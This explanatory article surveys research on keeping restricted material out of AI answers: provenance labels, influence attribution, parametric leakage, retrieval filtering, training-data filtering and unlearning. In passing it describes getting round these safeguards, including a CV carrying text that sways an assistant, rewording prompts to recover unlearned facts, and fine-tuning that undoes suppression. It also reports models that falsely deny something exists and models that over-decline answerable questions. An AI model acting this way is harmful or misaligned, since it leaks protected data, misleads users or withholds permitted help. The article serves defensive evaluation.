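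The method's success rate varies widely. In a test with 14 documents of invented personal data per question, it identified exactly the right sets of documents for 86% of questions. In a test with pairs of news articles, a looser label was possible for 647 of 3,465 questions, and the method found it for 57% of those with a small Llama 2 model and 39% with a large one. With the small model, 23% of the loosened labels left out a document the answer had needed, so the model had to generate the answer again without it. In 20 agent conversations where a looser label was possible, the method found it in 17 with the small model and 19 with the large one. Testing each looser label requires another run of the model. This is practical with two labels, such as "personnel only" and "all staff", but the number of runs can grow exponentially if every document has its own label.

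### Measuring influence

Other methods try to score each input's influence on the original answer, which would avoid the rerun. *GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) measures this influence in bits, the standard unit of information. It estimates how much the probabilities of the next word would change in response to small random changes in the numbers that represent an input inside the model. In one example, an assistant screened a CV that contained text meant to sway its recommendation. GIF attributed 82 bits of influence to that text and 27 to the employer's hiring criteria.

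A computer-checked proof shows that GIF's score doesn't underestimate the information that passes through, as long as the nudges are small enough. Replacing one salary with another is too large a change for the proof to cover. GIF was also weaker on leaks of private information than on manipulation. Štorek and colleagues measured how often a violation scored higher than a harmless case; guessing would give 50%. At the most generous setting, the averages were 91% and 92% on two sets of manipulation tests and 75% on the privacy tests.

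*Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains why small nudges can miss a decisive input. If the model gives its chosen word a probability of *p*, the largest influence GIF can register is proportional to 1 − *p*. Suppose the officer asks whether a colleague earns more than the handbook's maximum, and the model answers "Yes" with 99.9% certainty. The answer depends entirely on the salary file, but nudging the file's numbers barely changes that certainty, so the file's score is close to zero. On the 20% of outputs where models were most confident, GIF ranked a used input above an unused one in 63% to 75% of comparisons, depending on the model.

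Removing one input at a time has a different weakness. If the same salary appears in the file and in an email, removing either leaves the answer unchanged, so neither seems to have had any influence. When Xu and colleagues inserted two extra copies of a value, this method's accuracy on the same kind of comparison fell from 93–97% to 54–69%. Siddiqui and colleagues' method is safer here because it removes everything with the restricted label at once. Any remaining copy has a label that permits its use, though that label may be wrong.

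Sightline, Xu and colleagues' own tool, uses the model's attention, the weights that determine how much each word of the output draws on each word of the input. Since models also attend to text they don't use, the tool learns from annotated examples which patterns indicate real use. In tests on prompts from public software projects, when set to miss about 1% of the inputs that had shaped the output, it removed between 44% and 66% of the unnecessary labels. Only 12% to 14% of the inputs were unnecessary, so this removes about 5% to 9% of all labels. A search that returns ten passages probably includes more unused ones, so there would be more labels to remove. In a test on an agent, Sightline removed half of the unnecessary labels and missed about 4% of the real dependencies.

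The 1% is an average that holds only if the questions in use resemble those used to set the threshold. If 10,000 answers depended on the salary file, about 100 would lose the file's label. An employee could also keep asking until an answer lost the label. These methods seem suitable for deciding which restricted answers a person should review, but letting them release pay records unsupervised would be reckless.

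### Letting someone remove the label

An authorised person can also remove a label, which is called declassification. The personnel officer might read the assistant's answer, see that it contains only pay bands from the handbook, and approve it for the engineers' chat. This guarantees only that someone with authority made the decision. It relies on that person noticing everything sensitive in the text, including what readers could work out from it.

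That assumption weakens as requests increase. If an office asks 500 questions a day and 40% of the answers become restricted, staff could request up to 200 approvals a day. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* warns that people approve permission prompts they don't understand and that administrators make policies too loose. Costa and colleagues also mention fatigue from constant confirmations.

FIDES can limit the separate model that reads restricted text to a fixed kind of reply, such as yes or no, and record this limit in the label. A policy may then release a yes-or-no reply where it would block a sentence, because the reply carries at most one bit of information. The one-bit limit applies to each reply separately, so many replies together can reveal much more.

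Declassifying a document is often easier than declassifying a stream of answers. The personnel office could write a one-page summary of how it sets pay, check it carefully once and label it for all staff. A system using Siddiqui and colleagues' method could then answer many questions from that page and drop the salary file's label without anyone's approval.

### Why a citation is not a label

A label has to cover every source that could have shaped the text, so it can't be based only on the sources an AI answer cites. Suppose the assistant reads both the handbook and the salary file, writes that senior engineers "usually earn near the top of their band", and cites the handbook for the bands. If the label were based on that citation, the answer would be open to all staff. The intersection rule restricts it to the personnel office, which is correct because the word "usually" came from the salaries.

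Siddiqui and colleagues asked models which documents had influenced an answer. With 14 documents, the small Llama 2 model named exactly the right sets for 1.6% of questions and the large one for 12.7%. The task was easier in the agent conversations, which had only two labels. Where a looser label was possible, the small model found it in 45% of cases and the large one in 80%. These models date from 2023, and the researchers say better prompts might improve the results.

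Newer models can do much better as outside judges. Xu and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1 read each prompt and output and decide whether the output reflected a given input. The three agreed substantially even before they saw each other's reasons. A much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, answered yes almost every time, so its verdicts were nearly useless. A strong judge took about 13 seconds and cost about 4 cents per input, or about 40 cents for an answer based on ten passages.

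Such a judge could catch citations to pages that contributed nothing, but it would still check only for visible use. If the salary file contradicts the handbook's claim that pay rises every year, the model might leave the claim out, and the answer would then have no sentence to which a citation of the salary file could be attached.

### The input without a label

All these methods label what enters the context, but the model's weights normally have no label. Costa and colleagues assume the model is trusted and public. Labels therefore can't stop the model from repeating to a pupil what it learned in training from a betting website the school bars.

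Siddiqui and colleagues' test can make the problem harder to see. Suppose a teacher's AI assistant retrieves that website's page on odds, but the model could have written the same explanation without it. Perplexity hardly changes when the system removes the page, so the answer doesn't carry the page's label. The second answer uses only permitted documents, but it can still repeat what the model learned from the same page in training.

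In principle, the model's weights could have a label like any other input. Under the intersection rule, their permitted readers would be the people allowed to read every document in the training data. If the pupil were barred from even one page among billions, they would be barred from every answer the model gives, including answers unrelated to that page.

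## Restricted material the model already knows

Even a perfect retrieval filter doesn't affect information stored in the model's weights. Parametric leakage occurs when restricted material reaches the reader from those weights rather than from a retrieved document.

The size of the problem depends on whether the material was ever public. A model trained on the open web has probably processed thousands of pages about betting, perhaps including the barred site's own, but it has never processed the employer's salary file unless the company trained a model on its own records. Blocking the salary file at retrieval therefore removes most of the risk, while blocking the betting site may remove little of it.

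### Reciting, restating and inferring

A model can recite, or reproduce a passage of its training text word for word. It usually does this with text that appeared many times in the training data, such as a famous poem or a standard legal notice. A program can detect recitation by comparing the answer with the original.

More often the model restates a fact in new words, as when it explains a bookmaker's margin, so comparing texts is little help. Whether the model states the fact at all can depend on how the reader asks. *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* (2026) points out that a model trained on "A is B" does not automatically answer a question that starts from B, and that models state a fact reliably only if they saw it in varied forms during training. A model might name a betting site's owner when asked about the site, but fail to name the site when asked about the owner.

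A model can also infer a restricted fact from permitted ones. Suppose staff are allowed to see that a team of three earns £180,000 a year in total, and two members have told everyone they earn £55,000 and £60,000. The model can work out that the third earns £65,000, although no document that staff can open states it.

Here all the clues could be in the context, but researchers have also tested whether models can make inferences from clues scattered through their training data. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) traces the subject to a 2023 experiment by Berglund and colleagues. They trained a model on a description of a fictional chatbot, Pangolin, which speaks German. When they later prompted the model as Pangolin, it replied in German, even though the prompt didn't include the description.

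*Connecting the Dots* (2024) examined whether censoring training data removes the censored knowledge. In one experiment, the researchers trained a model only on distances between an unnamed city and named cities. The model then stated that the unnamed city was Paris and used this to answer further questions. In *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), Imran, Lamb and Atkinson trained GPT-4o on the names and habits of invented chatbots. After seeing sample replies, it correctly named at least one of the chatbots that would have written them.

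*Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning* (2024), by contrast, found that every model it tested was weak at combining trained facts into new ones, even when the related facts were next to each other in the training text. The Paris experiment was perhaps easier because all of its training text pointed to the same answer, and clues in ordinary web text are much sparser. All these experiments used older models, so they probably understate what current ones can infer. For a downstream party, the results mean that removing every page that states a fact may not remove it from what the model knows.

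### Asking the same questions three times

A tester can measure parametric leakage by asking a system the same questions with no retrieval, with full retrieval (including barred documents) and with filtered retrieval. In an example with invented numbers, a school writes 200 questions about material on the barred site and counts how many the system answers correctly in each setup.

| Run | Correct answers out of 200 |
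|---|---|
| No retrieval | 60 |
| Full retrieval | 190 |
| Filtered retrieval | 70 |

The filter cuts the number of questions answered from 190 to 70, a drop of 120. The model could answer 60 without retrieval, so retrieval had added 130, and the filter removes 120/130, or 92%, of that addition. A vendor could truthfully advertise the 92%, but the pupil still gets answers to 70 of the 200 questions, or 35%.

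If the 60 questions from the first run are among those 70, most of the remaining leakage doesn't need retrieval, so improving the filter can't stop it. The other ten answers might come from copies the filter missed, or from inferences the model drew from permitted pages. The totals don't prove that the 60 are among the 70, because adding documents can also make a model fail a question it would have answered without them. To find out, the school has to compare the runs question by question.

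*Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used the first two kinds of run on public question sets that are supposed to require documents. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered between 31% and 82% of the questions without documents. On HotpotQA, whose questions draw on several Wikipedia passages, GPT-5 scored 50% with no documents and 84% with the right ones. The researchers then replaced the people, places and works in the questions with unfamiliar ones, and GPT-5's score without documents fell to 1.4%. An employer should expect a similarly low score for a salary file that has never left the company.

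A correct answer in the first run isn't always a breach, because the school's source rule bars one website and the model may have learned the same fact from a textbook. To test that rule, the school needs questions whose answers appear only on the barred site. The parent's content rule is easier to test, because betting advice breaks that rule wherever the model learned it.

The run without retrieval also tends to understate what the model knows. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that models that reason before answering don't by default reason in the way that best helps them recall facts. In *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025), models given a more structured prompt correctly answered questions they had first missed. The 60 is therefore a minimum, and a pupil who keeps rephrasing may get more.

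Some models have also memorized where to find material online. *FrontierFinance* (2026), a test of AI agents on financial research, tracked where each agent got the address of every page it tried to read. For Claude Fable 5, 26.7% of these pages were on domains that no earlier search had returned. The share was about half that for two other models and below 5% for the rest. If an assistant can open pages itself, a filter on search results alone will miss these requests. The school has to check each address the assistant opens, as an ordinary web filter does.

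### Memorised text when documents are present

A model might rely less on its weights when it has relevant documents to read. Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026) tested this for recitation in *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, using three open models with 7 to 8 billion weights. They took 50,000 random passages from a public collection of web text used to train language models. They gave each model the opening of each passage and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 32 tokens. They counted a passage as extractable if that probability exceeded e⁻¹⁶, or about one in nine million. They then repeated the calculation with a retrieved document placed before the opening, using either the most or the least relevant of 67,655 documents.

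With a 32-token opening, Llama 3 could continue 116 passages without a document and 95 with the most relevant one. The reported overlap implies that 88 passages were in both groups, so the document suppressed 28 and made 7 new ones extractable. With a 128-token opening, the totals were 659 without a document and 672 with one, and about 635 passages were in both groups. In all three models, 96% to 97% of the passages that were extractable after a long opening remained extractable with a relevant document present.

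Most of the passages that changed status were close to the threshold, but the probability of some changed greatly. Given the start of Keats's "Ode on a Grecian Urn", Llama 3 had about a one in 1.7 billion chance of continuing it correctly. The chance rose to about one in 6,700 with a retrieved text that included a discussion of words for a lover of silence, so a test without retrieval would have missed this passage.

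These counts are a poor guide to what an ordinary pupil would see. A pupil can't make millions of attempts, as an automated attack can, and even by this generous measure only 1.3% of passages were extractable from Llama 3 after a long opening. Formatting the text as a chat, as most products do, also lowered the rates substantially. The examples that Satvaty and colleagues print include directory boilerplate and a software error message as well as the Keats. But the study undermines any claim that adding documents erases what a model has memorized.

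Khaderi, Makhlouf and Zhioua (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy*, tested whether the protection that retrieval provides lasts over multiple turns of conversation. They used three older models whose training data included the emails of Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001. The system retrieved only Wikipedia passages, which the researchers had checked to confirm that they contained none of the email addresses or phone numbers they were looking for. They ran 200 scripted ten-turn conversations in each setting and counted a contact detail only if it was absent from the model's input when the model produced it. In the main experiment, between 29% and 53% of the matches were already in the input, so counting them would have mistaken copying for memory.

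The table gives the average number of real contact details the model revealed per conversation. "History cleared" means the model received only the current message, and "history kept" means it received the whole conversation.

| Model | No retrieval, history cleared | Retrieval, history cleared | No retrieval, history kept | Retrieval, history kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | 0.51 | 0.13 | 0.91 | 0.64 |
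| Pythia-6.9B | 1.68 | 0.29 | 1.77 | 1.09 |
| Pythia-12B | 1.87 | 0.33 | 1.57 | 1.16 |

Retrieval cut disclosure by 74% to 83% when the conversation history was cleared, but by only 26% to 38% when it was kept. Keeping just the previous turn led to about as much disclosure as keeping the full history. Chatbots need to remember the previous question, so most products will get the smaller reduction.

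Much of the protection also did not depend on what the system retrieved. Random Wikipedia passages of the same length produced 91% to 99.5% of the reduction with the history cleared, and 47% to 78% with it kept. Adding almost any text seems to make these models draw less on their training data.

Many Enron addresses take the form first name, dot, last name, so a model could sometimes construct a real address from a name in the conversation. After Khaderi and colleagues removed addresses that could be built this way, keeping the conversation history still multiplied disclosure by 3.6 to 4.4 with retrieval on. The models are several years old and weren't trained as chat assistants, so the averages don't transfer to current products. The comparison between one turn and ten is more useful, because a school that tests an assistant with single questions may find less leakage than its pupils do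 in longer conversations.

### When the document that matters is missing

After a filter has removed the barred pages, the system often finds related pages that don't contain the answer. If the model doesn't know the answer either, it should say so. *DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) measured how often models do this, using questions about the video game *Minecraft*. The archive contained the game's wiki as of 31 March 2025, which had the answers to 700 of the questions. The other 300 were about features added to the wiki later, and the researchers found no evidence that the models had learned about these in training. A model could use both the archive and its own knowledge, so declining was correct only when neither was enough to answer the question.

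The researchers tested 27 models, some of them with and without extended reasoning. Without retrieval, the models acknowledged ignorance on an average of 17.1% of the unanswerable questions. With one search that returned five passages, this rose to 56.4%. Allowing up to two more searches lowered it to 46.4%, while accuracy on the answerable questions rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%. For example, GPT-OSS 120B correctly declined to describe a creature called the Sulfur Cube after one search, but after further searches it found a page on the Magma Cube and described that instead.

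Larger and newer models were no better at admitting ignorance. Some denied that the thing in the question existed, in 32.4% of responses without retrieval and 13.8% with one search. When asked how much protection copper horse armour gives, one model replied that the game had no such item, so the answer was zero. If a filter removes a redundancy plan, an office assistant might likewise tell an employee that the company has no such plan. This keeps the document secret but gives the employee a false answer that they may rely on.

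DeclineCraft measures whether models recognise the limits of their knowledge, not whether they obey a restriction. Its unanswerable questions concern things the models had never learned. A model that loses access to a betting website still knows about betting, so it has less reason to decline.

### Challenged books and a school's own list

Books are a useful test of what models do by default with material they know and some people want restricted. In *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books*, Yu, Knox and Wang (2026) chose 200 books that, according to the American Library Association, people had formally asked American schools or libraries to remove or restrict. They matched these with 200 books that had no recorded challenge. They put 17 questions about each book to six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, and collected 40,800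 answers.

The models refused 30 times, or 0.07% of the time. For the challenged books, they refused 27 times out of 20,400, or 0.13%. The answers differed much more in tone. Warnings such as "mature content" appeared in 44.6% of answers about challenged books and 33.3% of answers about other books. Hedging phrases such as "it depends on" were about 3 percentage points more common for the challenged books.

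The gap in warnings depended heavily on the wording of the question. It was 13.5 points when a parent asked whether a 14-year-old should read the book. It vanished when someone asked for the most explicit scenes, because the models attached warnings to both groups. The largest gap, 19 points, came from a request to explain for a library catalogue why people had challenged the book. That figure is probably inflated, because an accurate answer has to name the objection and the researchers' keyword search counted words such as "explicit" as warnings.

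The study shows that a school can't rely on these models' defaults, but not whether they would obey an instruction to refuse, since nobody gave them one. If a school withdraws a novel from its library and excludes every page about it from retrieval, the model can still summarise the plot, and without further instructions it almost certainly will.

The warnings won't match the school's list either. Yu and colleagues suggest that models learn a book's reputation from news reports, press releases and campaign material in their training data. The challenged group includes *1984* and *To Kill a Mockingbird*, which many schools teach. The assistant may therefore warn pupils about *1984* at a school that assigns it, and give no special treatment to a book that only that school has withdrawn. So the school has to supply its own list and decide what the list restricts. A rule against lending a book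 is much narrower than a rule against discussing it, and only the narrower rule lets a pupil use the assistant to write about why the school withdrew the book.

### Answering only from the supplied passages

The usual countermeasure is to tell the model to answer only from the retrieved passages and to decline if they don't contain the answer. If the model complies, the retrieval filter controls the facts in the answer as well as the documents in the context. In the invented example, the model would no longer give the 60 answers that needed no retrieval unless a permitted page also contained them.

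The instruction can't stop the model from using what it learned in training, because the model needs that knowledge to read the passages and write the reply. Even a model that follows the instruction strictly has to know what "odds" means. The model has to judge where understanding a passage ends and adding to it begins. The instruction also doesn't stop the model from combining permitted pages into a betting tip.

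Commercial systems vary widely in how well they keep to the documents they are given. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) tested three products on the same 1,000 documents and 1,000 questions. The documents turned out not to contain the answers to 18 of the questions, so any answer to those had to come from somewhere else. Each product got these 18 questions three times, for a total of 54 trials. Google's product answered 53 times (98%), OpenAI's 12 times (22%) and CustomGPT.ai's 9 times (17%). Of Google's 53 answers, 33 were correct. A test of accuracy alone would have counted those 33 as successes, although they did not come from the documents.

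The researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, and 18 questions are too few to separate the two lower rates. The Google and OpenAI products also had instructions to rely on the documents and wording for declining to answer, while CustomGPT.ai's product was mistakenly given no such wording. Google's result is more worrying given those instructions, though its product was running a small, fast model with minimal reasoning. A school or employer can use the same method without access to the system's internals by asking questions whose answers it knows are missing from the documents.

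When retrieval returns little text, restricting a model to that text can make it decline questions that the archive could answer. In a side experiment, Thakur and colleagues gave nine model set-ups a single retrieved passage and a strict instruction to use nothing else. The models declined 93% to 99% of the unanswerable questions, but also 33% to 78% of the questions that the archive could answer. When they could use their own knowledge, they declined 5% to 19% of those answerable questions.

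Most of this overblocking comes from the search rather than from excessive caution. The search returned the passage each question was based on in only 46% of cases, so a model that followed the instruction had to decline many of the rest. A set-up that declined only 33% must have answered some questions without that passage. It may have found the fact in another passage or used its own knowledge despite the instruction.

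Training a model to stay within the passages has similar drawbacks. Trust-Align rewards a model for answering from retrieved documents and declining otherwise. On DeclineCraft, this training raised a small model's rate of correctly declining from 35.7% to 89.3%. But the trained model attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions, and its overall accuracy fell from 49.1% to 22.7%. The five search results included the relevant passage for 91% of those questions, so the model often declined even when it had been given the answer. A larger version behaved similarly. Thakur and colleagues note that their test also accepts answers from the model's own knowledge, which Trust-Align trains models not to give, so it is a harsh test of the method.

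The strict instruction suits a narrow subject with thorough documents, so an employer might accept this trade for an assistant that answers questions about a complete and well-indexed staff handbook. Most schoolwork isn't like that, and a pupil researching an essay would lose a great deal because no school can supply good passages for every question.

Some researchers are doing the opposite, training models to fall back on their own knowledge when the retrieved text is wrong. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) describes a method that rewards this. On one set of questions with deliberately misleading passages, it raised accuracy to 37.3%, from 8.1% with ordinary retrieval. Most users would want a model that can spot a false page. But the same habit could lead the model to supply material that a school's filter has removed, because it can't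 tell from the passages alone whether a missing page was blocked or just hard to find.

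## Removing material from the model for everyone

To stop a model from falling back on what it learned about betting in training, a developer has to change what the weights contain. The developer can leave the material out of the training data, which is called data filtering, or alter a finished model so that it no longer produces the material, which is called unlearning. Filtering can keep a model from learning detailed facts, while unlearning often only hides them. Both methods change the model for everyone, so a rule meant for one school's pupils would also apply to millions of adults.

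### How a developer filters training data

A training collection can contain hundreds of millions of documents, far too many for people to read, so developers filter it with software:

1. Define the category by collecting documents that belong in it and documents that don't.
2. Search the whole collection for telltale words, which is cheap, and set aside the documents that contain them.
3. Run a classifier, a small model trained on the examples, to estimate how likely each of these documents is to belong to the category.
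4. Drop every document that scores above a chosen threshold, and train the model on the rest.

The developer first has to decide which material belongs in the restricted category, and this can be difficult. A page of betting tips clearly belongs in "betting", but a textbook chapter on odds or a news report about a footballer's gambling debts is harder to classify.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues used this procedure to keep models from learning specialist biology that might help someone make a weapon. They measured the effect with harmless questions on related subjects. Their blocklist had 6,178 scientific terms, and documents containing at least two of them went to the classifier. More than 90% of documents skipped the classifier, so filtering added less than 1% to the computation used for training. They then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion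 weights, on 550 billion tokens.

The strictest version removed every document the blocklist caught, without using the classifier. This removed about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9% in a short final phase. A looser version used the classifier in the final phase and removed 5% of the documents there. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Guessing would score 25% on either biology test.

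| Filter | Biology, options shown | Biology, options hidden | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
| Blocklist only | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| Classifier in the final phase | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing when the answer options were hidden. They did better when the options were shown, perhaps because the options still contained hints even after the researchers removed 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. Scores on general knowledge, reading and common sense hardly changed.

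### What the filter misses and what else it removes

On a test set that included ordinary web pages, the blocklist caught 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. The classifier made mistakes too, because the researchers had set its threshold very low. It dropped an encyclopedia article about a college basketball tournament cut short by the Covid pandemic, and a news report on oil prices that mentioned a new variant of the virus. Raising the threshold to 50% reduced the share of documents the filter dropped in the main phase from 8.42% to 0.94%. The blocklist alone had therefore removed about nine documents for every one that the classifier rated more likely than not to be relevant.

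Filters also let material through, partly because barred passages appear inside permitted documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, give the example of GPT-2, an early language model that learned some French from phrases quoted in the English pages it was trained on. They therefore filtered single tokens as well as whole documents, removing medical material from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion weights.

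Removing tokens left the largest model about as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. Removing whole documents was equivalent to using about 1/30 of the computing power. Both kinds of filtering lowered scores on two medical exams to about the level of guessing. Token filtering slightly reduced scores in biology, the nearest permitted subject, and had no noticeable effect on less related subjects.

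These results depend on accurate labels. Even the best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens. When Rathi and Radford deliberately added errors, the first few did the most damage. A lower threshold can make up for a poor classifier, but it removes more harmless text and weakens the model in other subjects.

A filtered model may still answer questions that it lacks the knowledge to answer. When asked about dry lips, one replied that they "can indeed be a symptom of various conditions, including cancer". After Rathi and Radford trained the models to decline medical questions, the model with medical tokens removed from its training data declined them twice as often as the unfiltered model, and it still answered ordinary requests. The model with whole medical documents removed declined ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. A developer that filters out a subject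 therefore also has to train the model to respond sensibly to questions about it.

### Facts and skills that survive

Removing every document that states a fact is difficult when many pages repeat it in different words. *Under the Influence* (2026) compared models trained on a full collection with models trained on the same collection without the text supporting certain facts. Accuracy on those facts fell by only 3.2 points for a model trained on Wikipedia and 3.7 points for another. The Wikipedia model scored just 13.4% on the full test, so its loss was larger in relative terms, but the models retained most of their knowledge. A school that persuaded a developer to drop one betting website from its training data would probably notice even less difference, since other sites explain the same odds.

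A model can learn a skill even when the filter removes every relevant example. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained chess models only on games in which neither king was ever in check. At the first check in a new game, these models' top-ranked legal reply matched the move actually played 65% to 68% of the time, compared with 68% to 71% for models trained on all kinds of games. The restricted models had learned to judge a position from the rest of the game.

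The models hadn't fully learned the chess rule that a player must get out of check. In a related experiment, a model that saw replies to check but wasn't trained to predict them gave about half its probability to moves that ignored the check. When the researchers restored that training, similar models needed less than 1% of the data that a new model would need to learn the skill, not counting a short warm-up. Marosi and Antal also withheld a programming language and the names of capital cities from models with 7 billion weights, and those models regained the knowledge quickly too.

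Marosi and Antal conclude that filtering delays a capability. As filtered models improve, they fall further behind unfiltered ones on the withheld skill, which fits Rathi and Radford's finding that filtering has more effect on larger models. But the improved models also need less data to catch up. This suggests that a model trained without any betting tips would still understand percentages and football results, and might need only a short explanation to turn them into a recommendation.

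Filtering also seems to work better on facts than on behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues tested small models that another group had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text. These models were only slightly harder to retrain into harmful behaviour than unfiltered ones, and some kinds of prompt drew harmful behaviour from them more often. The researchers suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in few documents, but not for a tone or a willingness to comply. The parent's rule against betting advice covers both knowledge and behaviour. A filter might remove the names of obscure kinds of bet, but a model can still learn to make recommendations by training on millions of pages about restaurants and shoes.

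### How unlearning works

Unlearning starts from a finished model, which avoids training a new one. The developer prepares a forget set, with text on the subject to remove, and a retain set, with text on everything else. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, write the general objective as choosing the weights *θ* that minimise

*E*[*ℓ*_forget(*x*; *θ*)] over the forget set + *E*[*ℓ*_retain(*x*; *θ*)] over the retain set,

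where *E* means the average over the texts *x* in the set. In the simplest version, the retain term is the model's ordinary prediction error, or loss, and the forget term is the same loss with a minus sign. Making the total smaller then raises the loss on the forget set and holds it down on the retain set.

For a single word, the loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct word. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.80 to the correct word in a sentence about betting, so the loss is 0.22. If unlearning cuts the probability to 0.01, the loss rises to 4.61. The retain term is meant to keep the loss near 0.22 for a similar sentence in a maths textbook.

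Building a forget set can take a lot of expert work. Zhu and colleagues had a language model write a textbook-style one from a single keyword. For the Harry Potter novels, this worked better than excerpts from the books. The method suits a content rule, since the developer needs only the name of a subject, but it doesn't help with the school's source rule, because text about betting in general also makes the model forget what it learned from permitted pages.

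Removing material also lowers a model's performance in nearby subjects, to varying degrees. Using a forget set compiled by experts, one method cut a Mistral model's score on the target biology questions from 67.5% to 30.9%, but it also lowered the score in ordinary college biology from 72.9% to 60.4% and in college medicine from 57.8% to 44.3%. On a Llama 3 model, the same method cut the target score even more, from 71.0% to 27.8%, while college biology fell by less than two points and college medicine by about six. A developer therefore can't assume that a method will preserve other subjects in a new model because it did so in an earlier one.

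In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) compared filtering with unlearning, again with medicine as the subject to remove. They also tried suppression during training, which adds occasional unlearning steps while the model learns from filtered data. The table gives results for their largest models, with about 1 billion weights. The first three columns show how much the loss on correct answers rose compared with an unfiltered model. The last shows how much medical text the model needed in further training to predict medical papers as well as the unfiltered model.

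| Method | Medicine | Biology | General subjects | Text needed to undo it (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter documents | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.03 | 100,000 |
| Filter tokens | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.12 | 230,000 |
| Filter documents, then unlearn | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.16 | 150,000 |
| Filter documents and suppress during training | 4.09 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 2,090,000 |

Unlearning after training did the most damage to the model's knowledge of medicine and also damaged its knowledge of biology. Further training undid unlearning almost as quickly as it undid filtering alone. Suppression during training lasted much longer and did about half as much damage to knowledge of biology as unlearning did.

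The 100,000 tokens needed to undo document filtering are roughly the length of a short novel. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted further training on up to 300 million tokens of specialist text. Much of the gap is probably because the two studies measured different things. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their style, but it needs the facts to answer questions. A pupil with a chat window can't retrain the model, so how the model responds to rephrased questions matters more for a school.

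### Whether the knowledge is gone

Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, tested whether changing only the wording of a prompt could recover unlearned answers. They applied six unlearning methods to three models, using BBC news articles, the Harry Potter books and specialist biology. Among questions that the models had answered correctly before unlearning and wrongly afterwards, rewording the prompt recovered an average of 51% of answers about news, 31% about Harry Potter and 54% about biology. The rate for a single method ranged from under 10% to over 80%.

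An ordinary pupil would probably recover less than the researchers, who used the original model to help word their questions and could try several versions of each. The biology questions were multiple-choice, so some of the recovered answers may have been lucky guesses. Still, the weights didn't change between the two attempts, and a model can't reliably answer questions about news articles if it no longer has the information, so the model evidently still had much of the knowledge.

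A model's answers about material it has unlearned can also be misleading. Before unlearning, one model correctly said that nurses in Scotland had accepted a 6.5% pay rise, but afterwards it said 7%.

Stronger unlearning leaves less knowledge to recover but eventually ruins the model. Zhang and colleagues attribute the damage to methods that penalise every word in the forget set, including ones like "when" and "get" that the model needs for everything else. When they ran unlearning for longer than recommended, models began to give irrelevant or meaningless answers. None of the six methods made the knowledge hard to recover while keeping the model fully usable.

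A company can undo the removal by accident. O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking, a related method that disrupts the model's internal processing of barred text. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly made circuit breaking ineffective, but had no such effect on models trained on filtered data. An employer that adapts a model to its own manuals could therefore bring back material the developer had suppressed, and might not think to check for it.

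### Knowledge handed back in the context

Suppose unlearning worked perfectly. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, argue that it still wouldn't settle what a model can say. Their argument has five steps:

1. Perfect unlearning produces a model equivalent to one that never trained on the barred material. No method can remove more than that.
2. Barred knowledge is built partly from ideas that permitted subjects also need, so the developer has to leave those ideas in the model.
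3. A capable model can learn something new from its context and use it straight away, without any change to its weights.
4. If the context supplies the missing piece, the model can combine it with what it still knows and behave as though it had never forgotten.
5. A developer that wants to prevent certain answers therefore also has to filter what goes into the model or what comes out.

Their example is a model that must not reason about tigers. The developer removes the concept "tiger" but has to keep "big" and "striped", because the model needs them for zebras. Anyone can then reintroduce the concept by describing a tiger in the prompt.

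O'Brien and colleagues' experiments support the third step. They wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when the relevant summary was in the context, even though they had never learned the subject. The test was easy because the summary contained the answer. Shumailov and colleagues also expect models to work out answers that no document states, and the chess experiment suggests how much of a skill can come from general training. Today's commercial models are much more capable than those in either study, so the third step is probably safer to rely on now than it was in 2024.

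This can happen even when nobody is trying to defeat the rule. If a school's assistant searches the web and retrieves a page of betting tips, the page supplies the material that the developer removed from the model. Circuit breaking reduced the filtered models' ability to use such passages, but none of the combinations tested withstood both further training and a document containing the removed material. Removal would also be a strange choice for a model that adults share, because a counsellor who treats gambling addiction may need a summary of the same page that the school wants to keep from its pupils.

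### Where removal still helps

The argument depends on someone or something supplying the missing knowledge. In a closed system, such as a revision chatbot with no web search, only the pupil can do that, and a pupil who asks for a fact usually doesn't have it. Removal could work well there, especially for facts the model can't derive from anything else, such as a stranger's phone number.

Shumailov and colleagues don't apply their argument to unlearning for privacy, and it would be weaker there. Someone who types a phone number into the prompt learns nothing when the model repeats it. Leaving phone numbers out of the training data prevents the more serious case, in which the model gives a number to someone who didn't have it.

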